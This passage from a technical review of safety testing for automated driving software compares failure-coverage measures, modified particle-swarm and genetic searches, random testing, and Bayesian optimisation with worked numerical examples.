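The measure also breaks down as the number of parameters grows, because each ball fills a rapidly shrinking share of the parameter space. A ball with a radius of 0.05 fills 10% of the space with one parameter, 0.8% with two and about 0.05% with three. With five, a thousand balls that don't overlap fill only 0.16%. With ten, even a ball of radius 0.5, which spans the parameter space, fills only about 0.25% of it. Small balls then rarely overlap unless the search repeats nearly identical tests, so the measure becomes little more than a count of failures.

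### Distance from the true failures

If the tester has a map of the true failures, it's possible to measure how well the failures found represent them. Sorokin and colleagues do this with *Coverage Inverted Distance*. They run tests on an even grid and keep the failing points as a reference set *Z*. For each point in *Z*, they find the distance to the nearest failure in the set *A* that the search found, and then take the average:

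CID(*A*, *Z*) = (1/|*Z*|) Σ min *d*(*z*, *a*),

where the sum runs over every *z* in *Z*, and the minimum is over every *a* in *A*. Lower is better, and zero means that the search found every failure in the reference set.

In the one-parameter example with a very fine grid, search 1 has a mean distance of about 0.217. It never reached the region between 0.10 and 0.20, so the failures there are on average 0.59 away from its nearest result. Search 2 has a mean distance of 0.025, because each of its failures is in the middle of a stretch 0.10 long. Finding the same failure again doesn't lower the mean distance. In one run of the valet-parking tests, a genetic algorithm found 429 failures and random testing found 89, but those from random testing were more spread out and covered the failure region better.

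In *Optimizing coverage of simulated driving scenarios for the autonomous vehicle*, Nabhan and colleagues (2019) want to find failures everywhere in the search space with as few simulations as possible. Sorokin and colleagues describe Nabhan's measure as the share of failing grid points within a fixed cutoff distance of a discovered failure. With a cutoff of 0.05, search 1 covers 50% of the failures in the example and search 2 covers 100%. A percentage is easier to understand than a mean distance, but the tester has to choose the cutoff, just as with ρ.

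Both measures give large failure regions more weight than small ones. On a grid of 25 by 25 tests covering the cut-in rectangle, including its edges, the software fails at 121 points in the wedge and one in the buggy patch. If a search finds all 121 failures in the wedge but never finds the patch, the mean distance is about 0.0005 and the share of failures covered within 0.05 is over 99%. Both scores are almost perfect, even though the search missed one of the two failure modes. On a grid of 20 by 20, no point falls inside the patch, so a search that found every failure in the wedge would get a perfect score on both measures.

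Sorokin and colleagues prove that the error of the mean distance shrinks in proportion to the grid spacing if the grid hits every separate part of the failure region. They could not confirm that their grid did. Their results changed little with finer grids or a different way of spreading the points, but that check would not have revealed a part too small for any of the grids they tried to hit.

The map also takes a long time to compute. Sorokin and colleagues' paper gives the running time for the 15,625 valet-parking tests as about 43 hours in one place and 86.8 hours in another. Adding a fourth parameter at the same resolution would increase this to between 45 and 90 days. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) measures how much of the boundary between success and failure a set of tests has evaluated. It also checks this measure against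 a complete grid, which was feasible because it needed only 1,152 trials with no other vehicles on the road.

A tester who has such a map no longer needs the search. Sorokin and colleagues therefore recommend their measure for comparing search algorithms during development, on systems small enough to map, rather than for judging the tests of a new system. For larger problems, they suggest computing it on a surrogate model or on mathematical test functions, which can reveal that an algorithm is poor but not how well an algorithm will do on real driving software.

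### Cheaper substitutes for a map

Random tests can replace the grid, since the failures among them are a fair sample of the failure region. This works with any number of parameters, but it produces few failures to compare with when the region is small. With the strictest definition of failure for valet parking, 1,000 random tests would produce about four failures.

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) measures coverage against a sample of true failures. Each true failure has a neighbourhood that extends to its *k*-th nearest true failure, so neighbourhoods are smaller where failures are crowded. Coverage is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one failure from the method under evaluation. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses the same kind of measure and estimates the true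 failures through random simulation. Both papers compare the results with the distribution of failures, so likely failures carry more weight than unlikely ones, whereas a grid weights all failures equally.

Zhou ran 11,000 tests with each of four methods, pooled all the crashes they found, and defined a method's coverage as the share of this pool that it had found. His own method reached 96.8%. A region that all four methods miss isn't in the pool, so missing it doesn't lower any method's coverage.

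Zhou's published figures allow a rough check of how complete the pool was. About 4.4% of the random tests ended in a crash, so around 2,640 of the 60,480 possible tests should crash. The figures for Zhou's method imply the pool contained about 2,600 crashes, but those for random testing imply only about 1,900. So the pool contained either nearly all the crashes or less than three quarters of them, depending on which figures are right.

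### Counting clusters and cells

Developers may care more about the number of different problems than about the volume of the failure region. Many recent papers therefore cluster similar failures and count the clusters. *Dynasto* grouped about 200 unique failures into about 12 patterns for each system under test. The researchers then watched videos of the failures and confirmed that unsafe driving by the software had caused them. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) also aims for distinct failures, because exploitation alone may produce duplicates.

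*SimFusion* describes each failing run by events in the run, such as the smallest distance, the top speed and the hardest braking, so it doesn't have to measure distances between random seeds. It pools the failures from all the methods under comparison and groups them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense clusters of points. A method's coverage is the share of these clusters that it reached. As with Zhou's pool, a failure mode that no method found isn't counted.

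The number of clusters depends on the settings. In the one-parameter example, if the tester groups failures that are no more than 0.15 apart, search 1 has one cluster and search 2 has two. If the limit is 0.05, search 2 has three. If the tester also requires at least three failures in a cluster, search 2 has none, while search 1 still has one. *SimFusion* sets this minimum at three failures for one driving system and six for the other. HDBSCAN treats isolated points as noise, so the results may omit a rare failure mode that the searches didn't find often enough.

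*The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025), which tests software trained by trial and error, uses another common algorithm, K-means, to group the paths the software took. K-means requires the number of clusters to be set in advance, so the number of "unique failures" can never exceed it.

A *feature map* avoids clustering by dividing the tests into fixed cells, for instance by how sharply the road bends and how fast the car travels. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a test or a failure. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* used feature-map coverage to rank programs that generate roads for testing lane-keeping software.

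*WM-Cov* also counts combinations of categories. It sorts each test by its setting, the type of interaction, the level of risk, the car's behaviour, the kind of failure and the test's validity. For each of these dimensions, it computes the share of categories that the tests contain, Cov_*d*, and for selected pairs of dimensions the share of combinations, Cov_pair. The overall figure is

Cov = α Σ *w_d* Cov_*d* + (1 − α) Cov_pair,

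where the weights *w_d* add up to 1, and α sets the balance between the two parts. Suppose there are three types of interaction and three levels of risk, and a tester runs three tests that each use a different type and a different level. They contain every type and every level, but only three of the nine combinations. With α = 0.5, the coverage is 67%.

A category counts as covered after a single test, however much it contains. The tester also can't know which failure cells the software could reach, an objection Sorokin and colleagues make to feature maps in general. A search may fill 20 cells with failures, but without the true failures for comparison, nobody can tell whether those are nearly all the reachable failure cells or a small fraction.

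### Diversity without coverage

Researchers often measure the diversity of the failures they find, or how much those failures differ from one another. Coverage compares the failures found with all the failures that exist. It received little attention for years. Sorokin and colleagues found that most earlier work measured only diversity, and in one group of the papers that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, most didn't mention coverage.

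One common measure of diversity is the average distance between pairs of failures. If the one-parameter example had a third failure region between 0.45 and 0.50, a search that found only the failures at 0.10 and 0.90 would miss it but still have an average distance of 0.80, the highest possible for failures in these regions. Finding another failure at 0.47 would mean the search had reached all three regions, but it would lower the average distance to 0.53, so a search that maximises this measure would favour leaving that failure out.

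Entropy, another measure of diversity, shows how evenly the failures are spread over the clusters. If *p_i* is the share of failures in cluster *i* and *k* is the number of clusters reached, then

*H* = −Σ *p_i* ln *p_i* / ln *k*,

which is 1 when every cluster has the same number of failures. A search that finds 50 failures in each of two clusters gets the top value, even if there are 16 other clusters it never reached.

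In the pedestrian tests for *SimFusion*, a tester who looked only at entropy would have picked a method that missed most of the known failure types. That comparison method, which used a surrogate model, had the highest entropy, at 91%, but reached only 11% of the failure clusters. *SimFusion* had the lowest entropy, at 43%, but reached 94% of the clusters.

### Full coverage of the parameter space

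Some papers use "coverage" for the share of the parameter space that the tests represent, whether or not those tests fail. In *Full Coverage Testing Method for Automated Driving System*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report 100% coverage for braking and cut-in scenarios, but this doesn't mean that they found every failure. The boundary they reconstructed from the tests between safe and unsafe driving had an error of 8%. Importance sampling covered only 72% of the parameter space but had a boundary error of 7%.

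Dividing the parameter space into cells and testing every cell can still miss failures if the cells are too large. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) tests software for surgical robots, whose instruments must pivot around a fixed point. The researchers divided the space of possible inputs into 5,075 cells. One of their methods ran at least one test in every cell but missed four failure patterns that other tests revealed, because different inputs in the same cell can fail in different ways.

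## Changing a swarm search so that it explores

A tester who wants more failure coverage can change how a search picks its next tests. Particle swarm optimisation, a common worst-case search, is easy to change in this way. It moves a group of *particles* through the parameter space. Each particle's position is a concrete test, and after every round the particles shift towards the lowest scores found so far. Engineers still use the method to look for a single worst case, as *PSO based optimization for identifying worst case crash scenarios* (Berberi and Mercorelli, 2026) does for vehicle safety systems.

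Other researchers have changed the swarm search so that its particles spread over several failure modes. One group reports much better coverage than random testing. Another group tested three related searches and found that none of them beat random testing.

### How the particles move

For each particle, the program stores a position *x*, a velocity *v* and the lowest-scoring point *p* that the particle has visited. It also stores *g*, the lowest-scoring point that any particle has visited. In every round, it runs the simulator at each particle's position, updates *p* and *g*, and then computes

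new *v* = *w v* + *c*₁*r*₁(*p* − *x*) + *c*₂*r*₂(*g* − *x*)

new *x* = *x* + new *v*.

The term *w v* is the *inertia*, which carries over part of the last movement. The term with *p* pulls the particle towards its own best point, and the term with *g* pulls it towards the swarm's best point. "Best" means the lowest score, and so the worst driving. The weights *c*₁ and *c*₂ set the strength of the two pulls, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1 that the program draws again each time. If a test has several parameters, the program applies the rule to each one.

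The inertia weight *w* affects how much the swarm explores. Sorokin and colleagues point out that particles with high inertia may jump over a failure region, while particles with low inertia may never leave the area they have already explored. If *w* is 0.7, a particle that moved 0.3 in the last round coasts another 0.21, twice the width of the narrower failure region in the one-parameter example from the discussion of coverage measures. In trial runs, Sorokin and colleagues got better coverage when they lowered the inertia as the search went on. They also had to make particles bounce back from the edges of the parameter space, because particles that stopped at an edge got stuck there. *Individual different state-based multi-swarm particle swarm optimization* notes that users often choose these settings by trial and error.

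### One step out of a failure mode

In the one-parameter example, the software fails between 0.10 and 0.20 and between 0.70 and 0.90. Suppose that a particle is at rest at 0.15, which is also its own best point, and that another particle has found a lower score at 0.80. With an inertia of 0.7, both pull weights at 1.5 and both random factors at 0.5, the new velocity is

0.7 × 0 + 0.75 × (0.15 − 0.15) + 0.75 × (0.80 − 0.15) = 0.4875.

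The particle moves to about 0.64, where the software passes. It has left its failure mode after a single test there.

With the same random factors, the next step takes the particle to about 0.735, inside the other failure region. If the score there is lower than at 0.15, that point becomes the particle's own best, and both pulls keep it in that region. If the score is higher, the two pulls balance at 0.475, halfway between 0.15 and 0.80. The particle then spends much of its time near the middle of the passing range, although the random factors will sometimes carry it back into a failure region.

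The result changes if the program replaces *g* with the best point of a small group of particles. If the group's best point is 0.15, all three terms are zero, so the particle stays where it is and repeats the same test. The benefit comes from the rest of the group. Another member at rest at 0.30 would move to about 0.19 and find a new failure in the first region. If the program used the whole swarm's best point, 0.80, that member would move to 0.675, where the test passes.

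*Individual different state-based multi-swarm particle swarm optimization* describes how, in ordinary optimisation, a whole swarm that shares a best point may settle on a local minimum and miss the global one. For a tester who wants coverage, sharing a best point is a problem even when the swarm finds the global minimum, because the more reliably the particles gather at the worst failure, the fewer are left to test the other failure modes.

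### Even starts, groups and restarts

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal critical-scenarios search method for test of autonomous vehicles*, changed the standard swarm at three stages of the search. (They are a different group from the Feng and colleagues who extracted cut-ins from the Ann Arbor recordings.)

The program first places the particles by *Latin hypercube sampling*. For ten particles, it cuts the range of each parameter into ten equal slices and arranges the particles so that every slice of every parameter contains exactly one. In the one-parameter example, one of the ten particles always starts between 0.10 and 0.20. If the program placed them independently at random, it would leave that region empty 35% of the time. The guarantee applies to each parameter separately, so it is much weaker for combinations of values. In the cut-in example, ten particles placed this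 way have only about a 1% chance of hitting the buggy patch.

Feng, Liu and colleagues divide the particles into groups that each follow the best point in their own neighbourhood, so different groups can settle in different failure modes. When the particles have converged, the program restarts the search elsewhere so that it doesn't use the remaining tests on a failure it has already found.

Restarting can make a search much more likely to find a small region. In the earlier example, a search that runs 50 random tests and then 950 more near the lowest score misses a region filling 1% of the parameter space 61% of the time. If it restarted with 50 new random points after every 250 tests, it would run 200 random tests in all, and the chance that all of them miss the region would fall to 13%. Restarts help less when the scores lead away from a region. If only 2% of starting points lead to it,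 50 independent restarts all miss it 36% of the time.

To measure coverage, Feng, Liu and colleagues use an index called *F1*. In its usual form, F1 combines two shares. *Precision* is the share of what the search marked as failing that really fails, and *recall* is the share of the true failures that the search marked:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a tester marks everything within 0.05 of a discovered failure in the one-parameter example, search 1, which found four failures between 0.74 and 0.80, has a precision of 94% and a recall of 50%, so its F1 is 65%. Search 2, which found failures in both regions, scores 100% on all three. If the tester marks everything within 0.20 instead, search 2 keeps its recall of 100%, but its precision drops to 38% and its F1 to 55%. F1 therefore falls when the radius is too large, whereas the volume around the failures keeps growing.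 However, calculating recall requires knowing the true failures.

Feng, Liu and colleagues tested the modified swarm on an artificial function and on a search for critical driving scenarios. In the driving experiment, with a stricter threshold and fewer samples, its coverage was 14% higher than the standard swarm's and 40% higher than that of random testing (Monte Carlo sampling). The abstract gives only these percentages, which could be percentage points or relative gains. If random testing covered 50%, a 40% gain would bring the modified swarm to 90% if measured in percentage points, or 70% if relative. Both figures are for the three changes together, so the contribution of each change can't be worked out from them.

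### Other ways to keep several groups

The groups can form in several ways. *Particle Swarm Optimization* (2018), a survey of the field, describes one method that groups particles by how close together they are. Another, called NichePSO, begins with one swarm and splits off a smaller swarm when it detects a possible separate minimum. Some of these methods require the user to choose a radius for each group, which is hard without knowing how far apart the failure modes are. Later versions adapt the radius during the search.

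When groups settle on separate minima, the tester still gets only a few points. Zhang and colleagues describe a two-step search that first looks for several local minima, then searches around each one for all the tests whose scores are within a given threshold. In the cut-in example, if the first step reached the buggy patch, the second would map the rest of it.

Genetic algorithms have the same crowding problem. They keep a population of tests, combine and mutate the lowest-scoring ones, and replace the rest. *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* (Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) sorts the population into *species* of similar tests and preserves each species, even if another has lower scores.

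Javanmardi and colleagues also judge similarity by the angles between the vehicles at the most dangerous moment, because two tests can have very different parameter values and still end in the same kind of collision. In the invented cut-in software, failures at a gap of 5 m and at a gap of 40 m can both be rear-end crashes caused by gentle braking. Comparing angles would put these failures in one species, whereas grouping tests by gap would separate them. But the buggy patch also produces rear-end crashes, so comparing angles alone would put both failure modes in the same species.

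Changing from a genetic algorithm to a swarm doesn't bring much diversity by itself. *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* (2022) compared swarm and genetic searches on a lane-keeping system. The swarm found at least one failure in every experiment, while some of the genetic tools did not. But almost all the searches that used the same description of the road found similarly diverse failures, and they needed an extra rule that rewards diversity to reach a high level. One genetic tool, GABExplore, could increase diversity given enough time because it keeps renewing its starting population, which is some independent support for restarts.

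### Particles that repel each other

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Perils*, present a testing tool called PtoP that has no shared best point at all. Its particles move towards danger and push each other apart, using a method called Stein variational gradient descent. A surrogate model *H* predicts how hazardous each position is, and a *kernel* *k* measures how close two particles are:

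*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−distance² / *b*),

where the bandwidth *b* sets how far a particle's influence reaches. The velocity of particle *i* among *N* particles is

(1/*N*) Σ [ *k*(*x_j*, *x_i*) · τ · slope of *H* at *x_j* + β · slope of *k*(*x_j*, *x_i*) with respect to *x_j* ],

where the sum runs over all particles *j*. The part with *H* leads the particles towards greater predicted hazard, and the temperature τ sets its strength. The slope of the kernel pushes particle *i* away from particle *j*, and β sets the strength of that push.

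With *b* = 0.01, two particles that are 0.04 apart push each other about 900 times as hard as two that are 0.30 apart. In the one-parameter example, the particles around 0.80 would have almost no effect on a particle at 0.15, so that particle would stay in its own failure mode. With a larger bandwidth, distant particles would influence each other more. PtoP sets the bandwidth from the median distance between the particles, so it changes as they spread out.

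However, each particle in PtoP is a road user in a single traffic scene, such as a cyclist or another car, rather than a separate test. Its position is where that road user starts relative to the vehicle under test. The repulsion therefore spreads the sources of danger around the vehicle within one test. To make the tests differ, PtoP picks the starting scenes by adaptive random testing.

Liang and colleagues ran 400 tests for each configuration and repeated everything four times. With the driving software Apollo on a small urban map, 23.06% of PtoP's tests led to a violation, compared with 18.06% for GARL, which uses a genetic algorithm. The paper's abstract reports this difference of five percentage points as a 27.68% improvement, which is a relative gain. Besides collisions, violations include crossing a solid line and standing still for more than 15 seconds.

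One comparison method, KING, started from random scenes and used the same gradient-based control of the traffic as PtoP, so it is the closest thing in the experiment to a random baseline for choosing starting scenes. PtoP's violation rate was two to four percentage points higher than KING's on the four maps, but the difference was not statistically significant on two of them.

The experiment also measured the average distance between the scenes that led to violations, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The two methods with genetic algorithms reached 0.28 to 0.30, KING's random scenes 0.29 to 0.30 and PtoP 0.32 to 0.33. The genetic algorithms added no variety over random scenes. When Liang and colleagues replaced the adaptive random testing in PtoP with plain random scenes, its average fell to between 0.29 and 0.30. Most of PtoP's extra variety across tests therefore seems to come from adaptive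 random testing, and little from the repulsion. None of these figures measures how much of the failure region PtoP found.

The balance between attraction and repulsion depends on the settings. At a temperature of 5, five times the default, the particles collapsed into a single mode and the road users piled up unrealistically.

### A search that never repeats a test

Zhou's search for crashes behind a slowing car follows one path through the grid of possible tests instead of moving a swarm. To pick the next test, the program raises or lowers one parameter by a random amount. After several rejected tests in a row, the limit on this amount depends on how dangerous the current test is. It is 10% of the parameter's range after a crash and up to 80% after a harmless test. The program then picks one of the two untried tests nearest to the new point. Changes that have led to dangerous tests become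 more likely in later rounds.

Simulated annealing determines whether the search moves to the new test or returns to the old one. The search always moves to a new test that is at least as dangerous. It moves to a safer one with probability exp(−Δ/*T*), where Δ is the increase in the shortest time to collision and *T* is a temperature that falls during the search. If the shortest time to collision rises from 0.5 to 1 second, the search accepts the safer test 37% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, but less than 1% of the time at 0.1. When the temperature reaches its lower limit, the program resets it so that the search can leave a known group of crashes. This is somewhat like a restart, except that the search continues from its current test.

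Zhou's abstract reports "84.00% coverage of safety-critical scenarios", but that figure equals the share of the search's own 11,000 tests that turned out to be safety-critical. For random testing, the share was 19%. The table sets this share beside the crash coverage, which Zhou measured against the pool of crashes described earlier:

| Method | Tests that were safety-critical | Coverage of the pooled crashes |
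|---|---|---|
| Zhou's full search | 84% | 97% |
| The same search without the nearest-untested step | 51% | 78% |
| Genetic algorithm | 57% | 77% |
| Random testing | 19% | 25% |

The step that looks for nearby tests not yet run added 19 percentage points of crash coverage. Zhou also gave the genetic algorithm a rule that replaces any repeated test with the nearest one not yet run. Such a rule makes a worst-case search gradually fill a failure region, because once the search has run the lowest-scoring tests, it has to move on to their neighbours. This works on a grid with tens of thousands of points and a budget of 11,000 tests. With continuous parameters, a search can keep running almost the same test without repeating one exactly, unless the tester also sets a minimum distance between tests.

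### Why a set of optimal tests cannot fill a failure region

Sorokin and colleagues argue that a large family of searches, those that minimise several scores at once, is in principle unsuited to coverage. In the valet-parking tests, one score is the distance to a pedestrian and the other reflects the car's speed at the closest moment. A test is *Pareto optimal* if any other test that is worse for the car on one score is better for it on another. The search tries to find all such tests.

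For example, suppose a tester of the invented cut-in software wants severe failures at ordinary speeds, so the search minimises both the smallest gap and the closing speed. At any closing speed, a starting gap of zero gives the lowest score. The Pareto-optimal tests therefore have a starting gap of zero and a closing speed between 0 and 20 m/s. They form a line along one edge of the rectangle, while the wedge of failures fills 17% of it. None of the tests in the buggy patch are on the line, because a starting gap of zero always scores lower at the same closing speed.

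Sorokin and colleagues explain this in terms of dimensions. With *m* scores, the optimal results form a set of at most *m* − 1 dimensions, while the failures usually occupy all *m*. In the parameter space, too, the optimal tests have fewer dimensions than the failure region, so they can't fill it, just as a line can't fill an area.

The argument holds only as the number of tests grows, because any finite set of tests has no area, even a random one. With enough random tests, every point of the failure region will have a test as close to it as one likes, whereas tests that gather on the line stay 62 m away from the patch, however many there are. The argument also requires enough parameters for the number of scores. If a test has only one parameter *x* and the two scores are *x* and 1 − *x*, every test is Pareto optimal, so the optimal set fills the whole range. The valet-parking tests have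 three parameters and two scores, so their optimal set would normally be a curve.

A search also runs many tests before it gets close to the optimal set, and some of those may cover parts of the failure region that the final set misses. Theory alone is not enough to judge how well such a search does in practice, so Sorokin and colleagues counted every failure found during the search.

### Three searches against random testing

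They compared three searches with uniform random testing:

- NSGA-II is a widely used genetic algorithm for several scores.
- The diversified NSGA-II has an extra score that rewards distance from earlier tests. In each generation, it also replaces the tests that do worst on the scores with new random ones.
- OMOPSO is a particle swarm for several scores.

The first system was the automated valet parking described earlier. The tests varied the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian started walking, and each method could run 2,000 of them. The second system was a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The searches distorted images of the digit 5 until the network misread them, with 1,000 tests per search and 20 starting images. Sorokin and colleagues ran every method ten times. They chose the settings of the three searches in trial runs, so poor settings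 are unlikely to explain the outcome.

The table gives the average Coverage Inverted Distance for valet parking. This metric is the mean distance from each true failure to the nearest failure found, so lower values are better.

| Definition of failure | Share of grid tests that fail | Random testing | NSGA-II | Diversified NSGA-II | OMOPSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 3.6% | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 |
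| Middle | 0.6% | 0.171 | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 |
| Strictest | 0.4% | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 |

Random testing had the lowest average in every row. It was significantly better than NSGA-II under the loosest and middle definitions (*p* = 0.0019 for both), but not under the strictest (*p* = 0.084). The paper's introduction describes the two methods as equal under the middle definition as well, which conflicts with the *p*-value of 0.0019. Random testing was significantly better than the diversified version only under the loosest definition. It was significantly better than OMOPSO under all three, but barely so under the strictest (*p* = 0.049). For the digits, it was significantly better than all three searches under every definition.

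Diversification still reduced the gap between NSGA-II and random testing, by 60.6% on average for parking and by 43.7% for the digits. The paper's abstract reports the mean of these two figures, 52.1%. For parking, though, the improvement over the plain NSGA-II was significant only under the loosest definition.

Sorokin and colleagues suggest that stricter definitions make random testing less effective, so it behaves more like the other methods. The averages only partly support this, because NSGA-II trails random testing by about 0.16 in all three rows of the table. Random testing's lead is no longer significant under the strictest definition, largely because its results vary much more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.14 compared with 0.004 under the loosest.

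The searches found failures sooner than random testing did. Under the strictest definition, NSGA-II found its first failure in iteration 3.4 on average, and random testing in iteration 10. In one run under that definition, NSGA-II found 111 failures, the diversified version 69, random testing 10 and OMOPSO 5. Random testing found fewer failures than NSGA-II but covered the failure region better, as it did under the loosest definition.

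### Why the results disagree

The number of scores probably doesn't explain why Feng, Liu and colleagues' result differs from that of Sorokin and colleagues. A standard swarm minimises one score, and the minimum is usually a single point, which covers even less of a failure region than a line does. If the modified swarm covers more than random testing does, something must stop it from settling at that point.

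Restarts and groups are likelier explanations. Sorokin and colleagues list no restarts among OMOPSO's settings, so the swarm may have stayed in the regions it found early. The diversified NSGA-II adds random newcomers, the closest thing to a restart in their experiment, and it did better than plain NSGA-II. Starting from evenly spread samples doesn't seem to be enough, because NSGA-II also began the parking tests with Latin hypercube sampling.

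The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two search methods. Suppose two methods search the one-parameter example on a grid with steps of 0.01. Method A finds every failure between 0.70 and 0.90 and none between 0.10 and 0.20, while method B finds every fourth failure in both regions. A ranks higher on the share of failures found, with about 67% against 25%. But B ranks higher on the mean distance from each failure to the nearest one found, which is about 0.01 for B and 0.18 for A. This could explain why Zhou's genetic algorithm covered three times as many crashes as random testing, while NSGA-II lost to random testing in the parking tests. Zhou counted exact grid points, and a search that found a quarter of the crashes, spread evenly over the grid, might have done well on distance. F1 depends on both precision and recall, so a ranking by F1 would depend on how large an area the tester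 marks around each failure.

How well random testing does also depends on the size of the failure region. For the digits, between 18% and 27% of the reference tests failed, so even a short random run finds hundreds of failures. Under the strictest definition of a parking failure, 2,000 random tests find about eight. If the failure region filled only 0.01% of the parameter space, about 82% of runs of 2,000 tests would find no failures. A search that follows the scores could still reach a region that small if the scores fall on the way there. Feng, Liu and colleagues report their gains for a stricter threshold, which makes the failure region smaller and random testing less effective.

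They also used fewer samples, and the parking tests suggest that having fewer samples favours a search over random testing. Random testing overtook the diversified NSGA-II only after 500 tests under the middle definition and after 1,500 under the strictest. A tester limited to 300 runs would therefore have got better coverage from the diversified search under both definitions, but by 2,000 runs random testing would have done at least as well, and it needs no tuning.

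A direct comparison would run the grouped, restarting swarm and random testing on the same system and measure both F1 and the mean distance. Sorokin and colleagues have published their digit-recognition experiment, so others can add a method to it. They couldn't publish the valet-parking system because it belongs to an industrial partner. But the digit experiment alone would be a poor test of the swarm, because its failure regions are so large that they are easy for random testing.

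## Weighting expected improvement towards new failure modes

A swarm search uses a few of its best points to choose new tests and ignores most of its other results, whereas a surrogate model uses all the results to predict the score of every test not yet run. The program can then compare thousands of candidates before running the simulator on one. *Expected improvement*, a standard formula for choosing among them, favors candidates that could set a new lowest score, which often means testing a known failure again. Researchers have changed the formula, or reserved some tests for other purposes, so that the search finds several failure modes.

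### Predicting scores with a Gaussian process

A *Gaussian process* starts from an assumption about how closely the scores of two tests are related. The *kernel* is the formula that expresses this assumption. Gong, Feng and Pan (2022), in *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis*, use a common one for a cut-in with two parameters:

*k*(*x*, *x*′) = τ² exp(−½ Σ (*x_j* − *x*′*_j*)² / ℓ*_j*²).

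The sum runs over the parameters. The amplitude τ is how far scores typically lie from their average, and the *length scale* ℓ*_j* sets how far apart two values of parameter *j* can be before their scores are only weakly correlated.

For example, take one parameter scaled to run from 0 to 1, with an average score of 10 m, τ = 8 m and a length scale of 0.1. A single test scores −5 m. If ρ is the correlation between that test and a new point, the model's prediction μ and its uncertainty σ at the new point are

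μ = 10 + ρ(−5 − 10)

σ = 8√(1 − ρ²).

At a distance of 0.05 the correlation is 0.88, so the model predicts −3.2 m with an uncertainty of 3.8 m. At a distance of 0.2 the correlation is only 0.14, so the model predicts 8.0 m with an uncertainty of 7.9 m, almost the same as before the test.

With more tests, the calculation uses matrices. Let *y* be the list of scores minus their assumed average *m*₀, *K* the table of kernel values for every pair of tests, and *k* the list of kernel values between the new point and each test. Then

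μ(*x*) = *m*₀ + *k*ᵀ*K*⁻¹*y*

σ²(*x*) = τ² − *k*ᵀ*K*⁻¹*k*.

The scores *y* don't appear in the second formula, so for a given kernel, the uncertainty depends on where the tests were, not on their scores. If a test scores 20 m below its prediction, the uncertainty around it falls just as much as if the prediction had been right.

The length scale can matter as much as the data. If it were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the same single test would give a prediction of −3.8 m at a distance of 0.2, with an uncertainty of 3.1 m. With a failure threshold of 0, the predicted chance of failure at that point would be 89% instead of 16%. Testers usually choose the length scales that make the observed scores most probable. *Sequential Experimentation to Efficiently Test Automated Vehicles* (Huang, Lam and Zhao, 2017) uses a simple kernel for convenience and recommends a better one wherever experts know how the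 vehicle is likely to behave.

*Bayesian optimisation* is the loop that alternates between running tests and updating such a model. Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, describe it in these steps:

1. Run some starting tests spread over the parameter space. A rule of thumb is two to five per parameter.
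2. Fit the Gaussian process to all the results so far.
3. Find the point where the acquisition function has its best value.
4. Run the simulator at that point and add the score to the results.
5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out or a stopping rule applies.

### Why expected improvement repeats a known failure

Let *s*\* be the lowest score so far. A new test improves on it by *s*\* − *s*(*x*) if it scores lower, and by nothing if it doesn't. The model gives a range of possible scores for each candidate, so the program can calculate the average improvement over that range:

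EI = (*s*\* − μ)Φ(*z*) + σφ(*z*), with *z* = (*s*\* − μ)/σ.

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution (the bell curve) and Φ(*z*) is the probability of a value below *z*. The first term favours a low predicted score (exploitation), and the second favours high uncertainty (exploration).

Suppose a test fails when its score is below 0, and the lowest score so far is −5. Candidate X is next to that worst case, and the model predicts a score of −4.8 there, with an uncertainty of 0.5. Candidate Y is in unexplored space, where the model predicts −1, with an uncertainty of 1.5.

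For X, *z* is −0.4 and the expected improvement is −0.2 × 0.345 + 0.5 × 0.368 = 0.115. For Y, *z* is −2.67 and the expected improvement is about 0.002. The search therefore tests X, although a failure there is almost certain and would reveal nothing new. Y has a 75% chance of revealing a failure in a new place, but it would have to score far below its predicted score to improve on −5.

Enough additional uncertainty at Y would change the choice. The lower confidence bound rule selects the test with the lowest μ − √β·σ, so it selects Y only if √β is above 3.8. With √β that high, the search would also test many points where failure is very unlikely.

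### Rewarding distance from known failures

A tester who wants new failures can instead multiply the probability of failure by the scaled distance to the nearest known failure. This product is an illustration, not a published criterion. Suppose X is 0.02 away from the nearest known failure and Y is 0.4 away.

| | Candidate X | Candidate Y |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted score | −4.8 | −1 |
| Uncertainty | 0.5 | 1.5 |
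| Expected improvement | 0.115 | 0.002 |
| Probability of failure | almost 100% | 75% |
| Distance to nearest known failure | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Probability × distance | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The choice reverses, and Y now leads by a factor of 15. If Y fails, it becomes a known failure, and the distance factor steers the search away from its neighbours. If Y passes, the model lowers the probability of failure around it. Scores far below the threshold get no extra weight, so the search isn't drawn towards the lowest score in a failure region it has already found.

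*Adaptive Design of Experiments for Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) combines danger and distance in a similar way. According to Gong and colleagues, it proposes two acquisition functions. One favours tests that the model predicts will go badly, and the other favours tests that it predicts will end close to the accident threshold. Both also favour tests far from all earlier ones, including those that passed, whereas the illustration uses only the distance to known failures. If a test 0.05 away from Y had passed, Y would still be 0.4 from the nearest known failure but only 0.05 from the nearest earlier test.

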